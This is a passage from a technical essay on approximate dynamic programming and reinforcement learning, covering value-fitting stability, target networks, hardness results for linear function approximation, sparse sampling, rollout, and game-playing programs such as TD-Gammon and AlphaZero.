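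Off-policy data are hard to avoid because people often want to evaluate a new policy using records of an old one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of economists who infer people's preferences from their recorded choices. One such method follows a policy that takes a fixed reference action in each state. People may have chosen other actions, so the guarantee for data generated by that policy does not apply.

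### When fitting is safe

In *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995), Gordon proved that fitting converges for a wide class of methods now called *averagers*. An averager estimates each state's cost as a weighted average of the targets at sampled states, using nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1. Examples are averaging the targets at the k nearest sampled states and linear interpolation on a grid, which Kochenderfer used for aircraft.

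If each target changes by at most d, any average of them also changes by at most d. An averager therefore never increases the largest difference between two functions, so applying T and then the averager is still a contraction. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* explains that averagers interpolate between the sampled states, whereas a least-squares formula can extrapolate and so amplify errors.

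Gordon also showed that approximate value iteration solves a different problem exactly. Suppose the estimate for wear 37 is 0.3 times the estimate for wear 30 plus 0.7 times the estimate for wear 40. In that problem, a machine that reaches wear 37 jumps at once to wear 30 with probability 0.3 or to wear 40 with probability 0.7.

*Convergence and Divergence in Standard and Averaging Reinforcement Learning* points out that solving a different problem can give wrong values. If averaging the correct J* over the sampled states changes it by at most e, the final error is at most e/(1 − γ). Keeping e small requires sample points near every state that matters, and the number of points needed again grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so averagers are a safe choice mainly when there are few variables.

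The other safe case is a linear formula trained on data from the states the policy itself visits, but the guarantee covers only a fixed policy. In practice the decision maker also wants to improve the policy. Each change in the weights may then change the greedy actions, which changes both the targets and the states he visits. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* proves that several methods can diverge when the policy is always greedy, even TD(1), which does not bootstrap.

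### Remedies and when they provably work

Baird proposed minimising the squared difference between the two sides of Bellman's equation. Ordinary TD treats the target as fixed and moves only the estimate towards it, while Baird's method accounts for the fact that changing the weights also moves the target. It converges, but to a different solution from TD's. In the machine example with one feature, it gives a worn machine a cost of 3.56, compared with 5 from TD and 18.966 from the best fit.

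Using several observed costs before relying on an estimate also helps. With n observed stages, both targets in the two-state problem are 2γⁿw, so the multiplier is 1.2γⁿ. It first falls below 1 at n = 2 when γ = 0.9, and at n = 19 when γ = 0.99. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves in general that TD converges with off-policy data once n is large enough.

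A third remedy is to add a penalty for large weights to the least-squares problem. With a penalty of ηw′², the multiplier becomes 6γ/(5 + η), so at γ = 0.9 any η above 0.4 stops the growth. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which is the correct value here, but in most problems it would bias the estimates.

The program can also cap the estimates, since no cost-to-go can exceed the largest stage cost divided by 1 − γ. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable method that uses such a cap and a target network (explained below). The number of samples the method needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the error permitted on top of the error due to the formula. The error due to the formula can be large. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the program caps estimates in the two-state problem at 50. If the weight starts out positive, it stops growing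 at 27, and the estimate for the second state stays at the cap, although the true cost is 0.

#### Target networks

The most common remedy is the *target network*. The program keeps two copies of the weights. The old copy supplies the targets while the new copy takes m steps towards them, and then the program replaces the old weights with the new ones. With m = 1, this is ordinary TD. As m increases, it approaches fitted value iteration, because the new copy has time to reach the best fit.

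*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-learning, which fits a neural network to the action costs Q(s,a), combines all three parts of the deadly triad. It attributes the method's success to target networks and *experience replay*, training on a random selection of stored past transitions. These made learning stable enough in practice, although instability remained a risk.

Target networks cannot prevent divergence in the two-state problem when γ is above 5/6. The m steps move the weight part of the way from w to 1.2γw, which is further from zero than w, so they move the weight in the wrong direction. Target networks do help on Baird's problem, because the full fit converges there.

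Fitting fully in each round can also cause divergence. If the second state's feature is −2 instead of 2, the first state makes up 90% of the sample, and γ = 0.99, each full fit multiplies the weight by −1.066, so the weight alternates in sign and diverges. A program that moves only halfway to the fit in each round multiplies the weight by −0.033 and converges almost at once.

*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) explains such cases for the evaluation of a fixed policy. It shows that TD, target networks and full fitting are three ways of solving the same system of linear equations by repeated correction. They differ only in the matrix that multiplies each correction, which determines whether the corrections shrink. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each method to converge, and proves that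 TD can converge when full fitting does not, and vice versa.

If TD converges for small enough steps, it also does so with a target network for any fixed m, but the permitted step size may shrink towards zero as m grows. If some features are combinations of others, holding the targets fixed for longer can cause divergence. Wu and colleagues conclude that slow target updates, which people usually regard as stabilising, can destabilise learning when the features are poor.

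The problem is harder when the decision maker also chooses the actions, because the projected optimality equation may have no solution or several. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions under which target networks still work for linear formulas. Each policy has a matrix that describes how one round of full fitting changes the errors in the weights. If products of these matrices shrink to zero whatever order the policies occur in, the projected equation has exactly one solution, and the method converges to it with a suitable fixed step size for every large enough m.

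Lee proves the same for *soft* updates, which move the old copy a fraction of the way towards the new one after every step, provided that the fraction is small enough. Earlier proofs needed caps, penalties or other changes to the method, or left some error in the limit. Lee's main analysis uses average updates without sampling noise, but standard methods can extend it to include that noise.

The condition is difficult to check in a large problem because each policy has its own matrix, and even a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. The theorem explains why target networks often help, but it gives no guarantee to someone training a neural network, because the condition is so hard to check and the theorem covers only linear formulas.

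## What approximation can guarantee and what it has achieved

A formula with a few hundred weights solves the storage problem, but someone still has to find the weights. If the formula can represent J* exactly, one might hope that the work of finding them depends only on how many there are, because with d features, the exact costs-to-go of d suitable states would determine the weights through d linear equations.

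Nobody can observe J* directly, because a simulator returns only the cost of one stage and the next state. To observe an optimal total cost, the decision maker would have to act optimally at every later stage, which would already require the weights.

### Exactly linear values are not enough

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, assumed that the optimal value Q*(s,a) of every state and action is exactly linear in d known features, and that the algorithm may query a simulator at any state and action. They showed that finding a good first action over a horizon of H stages can still take a number of queries exponential in d or in H, whichever gives the smaller number.

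The proof uses a reward-maximisation problem in which one secret action, among a great many, is the best choice in every state. Taking it gives a reward and ends the game. The reward shrinks by a constant factor with each stage of delay. Other actions give no reward before the last stage.

To make the values linear, the proof uses a different unit vector as the features of each action, apart from some scaling and a constant. The weights are the secret action's vector. An action's value then depends on the inner product of its vector with the secret action's, which is 1 for the secret action and close to 0 for the rest. Wrong actions have small but nonzero values because the decision maker can still take the secret action one stage later.

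At most d vectors in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, 800 ln k dimensions are enough for k vectors whose inner products are at most 0.1, so about 24,000 features are enough to give 10¹³ actions nearly perpendicular feature vectors.

An algorithm can search for the secret action by trying actions one at a time, which takes trillions of queries. It can also study the last stage, where there are no later rewards, so the wrong actions must themselves give a small expected reward to keep the formula exact. Their reward is 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise. With inner products of 0.1, values shrink by a factor of about 4.5 per stage. After 20 stages the probability is around 10⁻¹³, and the algorithm would need trillions of queries to see a single reward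 of 1.

The proof depends on this randomness. If the last stage gave a fixed tiny reward, a single query would reveal it exactly and give a linear equation for the weights. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that for fully deterministic problems there is an algorithm that takes at most d suboptimal actions, however many episodes it plays.

The proof also requires many actions. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) reduced the number required to the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, which is 100 for d = 10⁸ features and H = 10,000 stages. They also proved that if the number of actions A is fixed and transitions are deterministic, a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A is enough for a loss of at most δ. With 10 features, 10 stages and δ = 0.1, (dH/δ)^A is 10⁶ for two actions and 10¹² for four.

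Replacing one choice among 1,024 actions with ten binary choices creates intermediate states that need features of their own. The lower bound implies that there is no general way to construct a small set of these features.

### Enough data, but too much computation

With two or three actions, a polynomial number of queries gives an algorithm enough data to find a good policy. But Kane, Lovett and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no randomised algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a fast randomised algorithm, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

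The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a game. In 3-SAT, the task is to assign true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has a form like "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The game's state is the current assignment. At each step, the player sees a condition that fails and must flip one of its three variables. A solution satisfies that condition, so at least one of the three variables differs from its value in the solution, and flipping that variable brings the player closer. The player earns a large reward for reaching the solution, and a larger one for reaching it quickly.

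The optimal value depends on the number of flips so far and the number of variables that are still wrong. The number of wrong variables is linear in the variables because, if xᵢ is 1 for true and 0 for false, a variable that should be false contributes xᵢ and one that should be true contributes 1 − xᵢ. A polynomial in this number is linear in products of the variables, so these products can serve as features. With 100 variables, there are 5,051 products of at most two variables, including the constant 1. These features are easy to compute, but their weights encode the solution to the puzzle.

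In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger bound under a stronger assumption, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above 0, no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in 2^(cv) steps. If it holds, finding a good policy takes a number of steps exponential in about the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller.

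OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. This is eventually less than 2^(cn) for every c above 0. The algorithm is deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that makes no errors, so the randomised hypothesis is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion independently, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a shorter disproof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

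The 2023 theorem is still correct as a conditional statement, but its assumption is false, so it no longer proves that anything is hard. The same is true of a quasipolynomial bound in the 2022 paper. The main result of the 2022 paper still holds, because it assumes only that NP and RP differ. The stronger bounds may still be true, since the failure of an assumption used to prove them does not disprove them.

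A weaker assumption would probably give a bound nearly as strong as the 2023 one. The new algorithm improves the exponent by a factor that grows extremely slowly, so 3-SAT might still need, for example, 2^(v^0.9) steps. The same game would then give a bound exponential in about d^0.225 instead of d^0.25.

The disproof has no practical effect on these planning problems. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility when there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

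### Assumptions under which fitting is efficient

Suppose a courier's next job always comes from one of 20 dispatch offices. His present job and action determine only the probability of each office, and each office hands out jobs with its own fixed probabilities. For any guess J, the expected cost-to-go after an action is then a weighted sum of 20 numbers, one for each office, with the office probabilities as weights. This holds even with 10¹² possible jobs. If the features are these 20 probabilities and stage costs are also linear in them, applying the Bellman operator to any guess gives action costs that a linear formula in these features can represent exactly.

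Problems of this kind, called *linear MDPs*, can be learned efficiently without a simulator. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) gives a method that adds a bonus to actions whose features it has rarely tried. With d features and T stages split into episodes of length H, its total loss relative to an optimal policy is at most about √(d³H³T), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 20 features and episodes of 10 stages, this comes to 0.28 per stage after 10⁸ stages and 0.028 after 10¹⁰. The bound does not depend on the number of states. The method also runs in polynomial time, according to *Efficient, Low-Regret, Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2024).

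A weaker condition is *linear Bellman completeness*, which requires only that the Bellman operator turn every linear formula into another linear formula. The room-heating problem with quadratic cost satisfies a version of it. The two-state problem in which fitted value iteration diverged does not, because the operator turned estimates of 1 and 2 into 1.8 and 1.8, which no linear formula in that problem can produce.

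Adding features to a formula can make it lose this property. In that two-state problem, a formula that can give only zeros is complete, since the operator turns zeros into zeros. Adding the feature with values 1 and 2 destroys completeness. By contrast, a formula that can represent J* can still do so after features are added.

Completeness lets an algorithm learn from polynomially many samples, but finding a fast algorithm has been difficult. The usual exploration bonuses are quadratic in the features, so adding them to the values makes them nonlinear. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of actions is constant. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions.

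Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, removed the limit on the number of actions for problems in which only the starting state and the rewards are random. Their algorithm goes through the stages in order, looking at each one for a small set of policies whose feature vectors can be combined, with bounded coefficients, to approximate those of every other policy. Data from these few policies are enough to estimate values in every direction of feature space that a policy can reach. Whether an efficient algorithm exists for problems with both random transitions and many actions is still an open question.

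A third approach assumes that every policy's values are linear, not just the optimal policy's. Given a simulator, some versions of policy iteration then need only polynomially many queries and steps. If the linear formula is accurate only to within ε, these methods guarantee a loss of order √d × ε. Weisz and colleagues cite a proof that reducing the loss to order ε can again take exponentially many queries.

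One cannot relax this assumption very far. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assumed that values are linear only for policies that are greedy with respect to some second linear formula. Finding a policy nearly as good as the best of these is NP-hard. They also proved an exponential bound for policies that choose actions at random, but that proof relied on the hypothesis that is now known to be false.

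| What the features represent exactly | Queries or samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| optimal values, many actions | exponential | exponential |
| optimal values, few actions, deterministic transitions | polynomial | not polynomial unless NP = RP |
| the result of applying T to any linear formula | polynomial | polynomial in some cases, otherwise open |
| values of every policy, with a simulator | polynomial | polynomial |
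| transitions and costs | polynomial | polynomial |

It is hard to check the last three conditions in a large problem, because each concerns all the states at once.

### Computing only for the state at hand

A decision maker in one particular state needs only one action. He can ignore the states that he will never reach and compute again when he arrives in the next state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a simulator then makes the work per decision independent of the number of states:

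1. For every action in the present state, draw C next states from the simulator.
2. Treat each of these states in the same way, until the tree is H stages deep. Give the states at the bottom a cost-to-go of 0.
3. Work back up the tree. The estimated cost of an action is its stage cost plus γ times the average estimate for its C next states, and the estimate for a state is the smallest among its actions.
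4. Take the action with the lowest estimate at the top.

This method runs backward induction on a random sample of possible futures. If an action has a million possible next states, the full tree has a million branches for that action, while the sampled tree may need only ten.

With A actions, the tree has about (AC)^H branches at the bottom. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the cost as of the order of (A/ε)^H simulator calls for an error of ε, where

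H = log(R/(ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ)

and R is the largest cost of a stage. With two actions, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, and with H rounded up, the formula gives:

| γ | Stages to look ahead | Simulator calls per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.2 million |
| 0.9 | 44 | about 10⁵⁷ |
| 0.99 | 688 | about 10⁸⁹⁵ |

The earlier sampling method, which covers every state, needs about 100,000 draws for each state and action at γ = 0.9. By these formulas, it needs fewer draws in total than sparse sampling needs for a single decision, unless the problem has more than about 10⁵² states. Sparse sampling is therefore useful mainly for short horizons.

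Some exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose each of H stages has two actions, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and only one of the 2^H sequences ends in a reward. With H = 44, there are about 1.8 × 10¹³ sequences, and nothing indicates which one ends in the reward.

Sharing samples can prevent this growth in some problems. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) draws one set of states for each stage and uses it to evaluate many actions, so the branches merge instead of multiplying. With 1,000 states for each of 44 stages and two actions, the method weighs 88 million transitions. It can guarantee polynomial growth with the horizon if the sampled states stay representative of the states the actions lead to. This condition is close to the restriction Bray found in Rust's random grids. In continuous control problems, the method matched or beat tree-search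 programs.

One can also change the objective. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) studies decision makers who receive a bonus for acting randomly, which replaces the minimum over actions with a smooth version. Its algorithm needs far fewer simulator calls than sparse sampling when the bonus is large, but has no advantage when the bonus is small and the problem is close to the original.

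### Rollout and tree search

*Rollout* looks ahead along single paths instead of a whole tree. The decision maker starts with a simple policy. For each action available now, he repeatedly simulates taking that action and then following the simple policy. He then takes the action with the lowest average cost.

Suppose the machine's owner starts with the policy "never replace", which costs 20 when the machine is worn. Replacing the machine once and never again costs 19.727 on average, so under rollout he replaces it. The simulated total for this option has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so 1,000 simulations give a standard error of 0.06, small enough to detect the difference of 0.273. He repeats the calculation whenever the machine is worn and replaces it every time, at a total cost of 18.966.

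If the averages are accurate, rollout is one round of policy iteration, done only in the states the decision maker visits. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the simple one, but it may still be far from optimal. The work grows in proportion to the horizon because each simulation follows one path.

A fitted cost-to-go can replace the zeros at the bottom of a look-ahead tree. If Ĵ is within ε of J* everywhere and the decision maker looks H stages ahead without sampling error, the loss is at most 2γᴴε/(1 − γ), because each stage multiplies the error by γ. With H = 1, this is the bound for greedy policies. In the machine example that attains the greedy bound, errors of 0.0575 made running and replacing a worn machine look equally good. Looking two stages ahead with the same estimates gives a cost of 19.115 for running and 18.965 for replacing, so the decision maker correctly replaces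 the machine.

*Monte Carlo tree search* runs more of its simulations on promising actions. Each simulation starts at the present state and moves down the tree, favouring actions with low average costs or few visits so far. It adds one new state at the bottom, estimates its cost-to-go by rollout or with a fitted function, and updates the averages along its path. In the usual versions, the action with the lowest average cost is eventually the best one. Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that this can take an extremely long time if a good action looks bad at first.

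### Programs that learned to play

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, showed in the early 1990s how well a fitted function could work without a guarantee. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, while Tesauro's larger networks had about 16,000 weights. The networks learned by temporal differences from games the program played against itself.

An early version, trained on 300,000 games, lost by 13 points in 51 games against leading human players. A later version, which trained on 1.5 million games and looked one move further ahead, lost by one point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. In a dice game, these are too few games to separate skill from luck. The results also measure strength against people, not how close the play was to optimal.

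DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) combines a neural network with tree search to play chess, shogi and Go. The network estimates the probability of winning and suggests moves, and the search uses both to find a better move. The program trains the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. This resembles policy iteration, with search as the improvement step.

In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself. It then won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6 against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. According to figures cited by Kane and colleagues, training it for Go took 5,000 specialised processors 13 days, or about 1.6 million processor-hours.

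Nobody knows what perfect play is in full chess, and the match did not measure how close AlphaZero came to it. Endgame tables allow an exact test in positions with few pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller used these tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design. Search corrected many of the network's wrong moves, but not all.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program, which ordinary amateurs could beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged badly. Training on games between strong players can make the average error small but leave large errors in positions those players rarely reach, and the greedy-loss bound depends on the largest error.

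### More data and longer horizons

AlphaZero could generate new games, but in many other problems the decision maker has only a fixed set of records. To test whether more records would be enough to solve such problems, Seohong Park and colleagues in 2025 trained several methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Many of the methods levelled off well below full success.

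Park and colleagues suspected that the length of the horizon was the cause. They tested this on an artificial combination lock, a long chain of states in which one can calculate the exact value of every action. Training with one-stage targets satisfied Bellman's equation more closely than training with longer targets, but its values were further from the exact ones because small errors at each stage had added up. For example, an error of 0.01 at each of 4,000 stages can add up to 40. If each target covers 50 stages of observed costs, such an error can enter at only 80 places, for a total of 0.8.

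On the robot tasks, methods that shortened the horizon made better use of additional data. The best of them combined longer targets with two levels of decisions, one choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing the actions to reach it. These tests measured how often the robot succeeded, and only the lock allowed a comparison with exact values.

The results differ when the program can keep collecting data. Oleh Rybkin and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could use small training runs to predict how much data and computation larger ones would need to reach a given score in simulated control tasks. More computation could partly replace data. The researchers chose the target scores, so the experiments do not show how far the policies were from optimal.

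Transitive RL, a later method by Park and colleagues, shortens the chain of errors further. It uses the doubling that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis applied to deterministic problems, but replaces the table of pairs with a neural network. In principle, a problem with 4,096 stages then needs 12 rounds of combination instead of 4,096. On long tasks with specified goals, it outperformed earlier methods that learn from fixed records. Like the exact version, it can fail when transitions are random.
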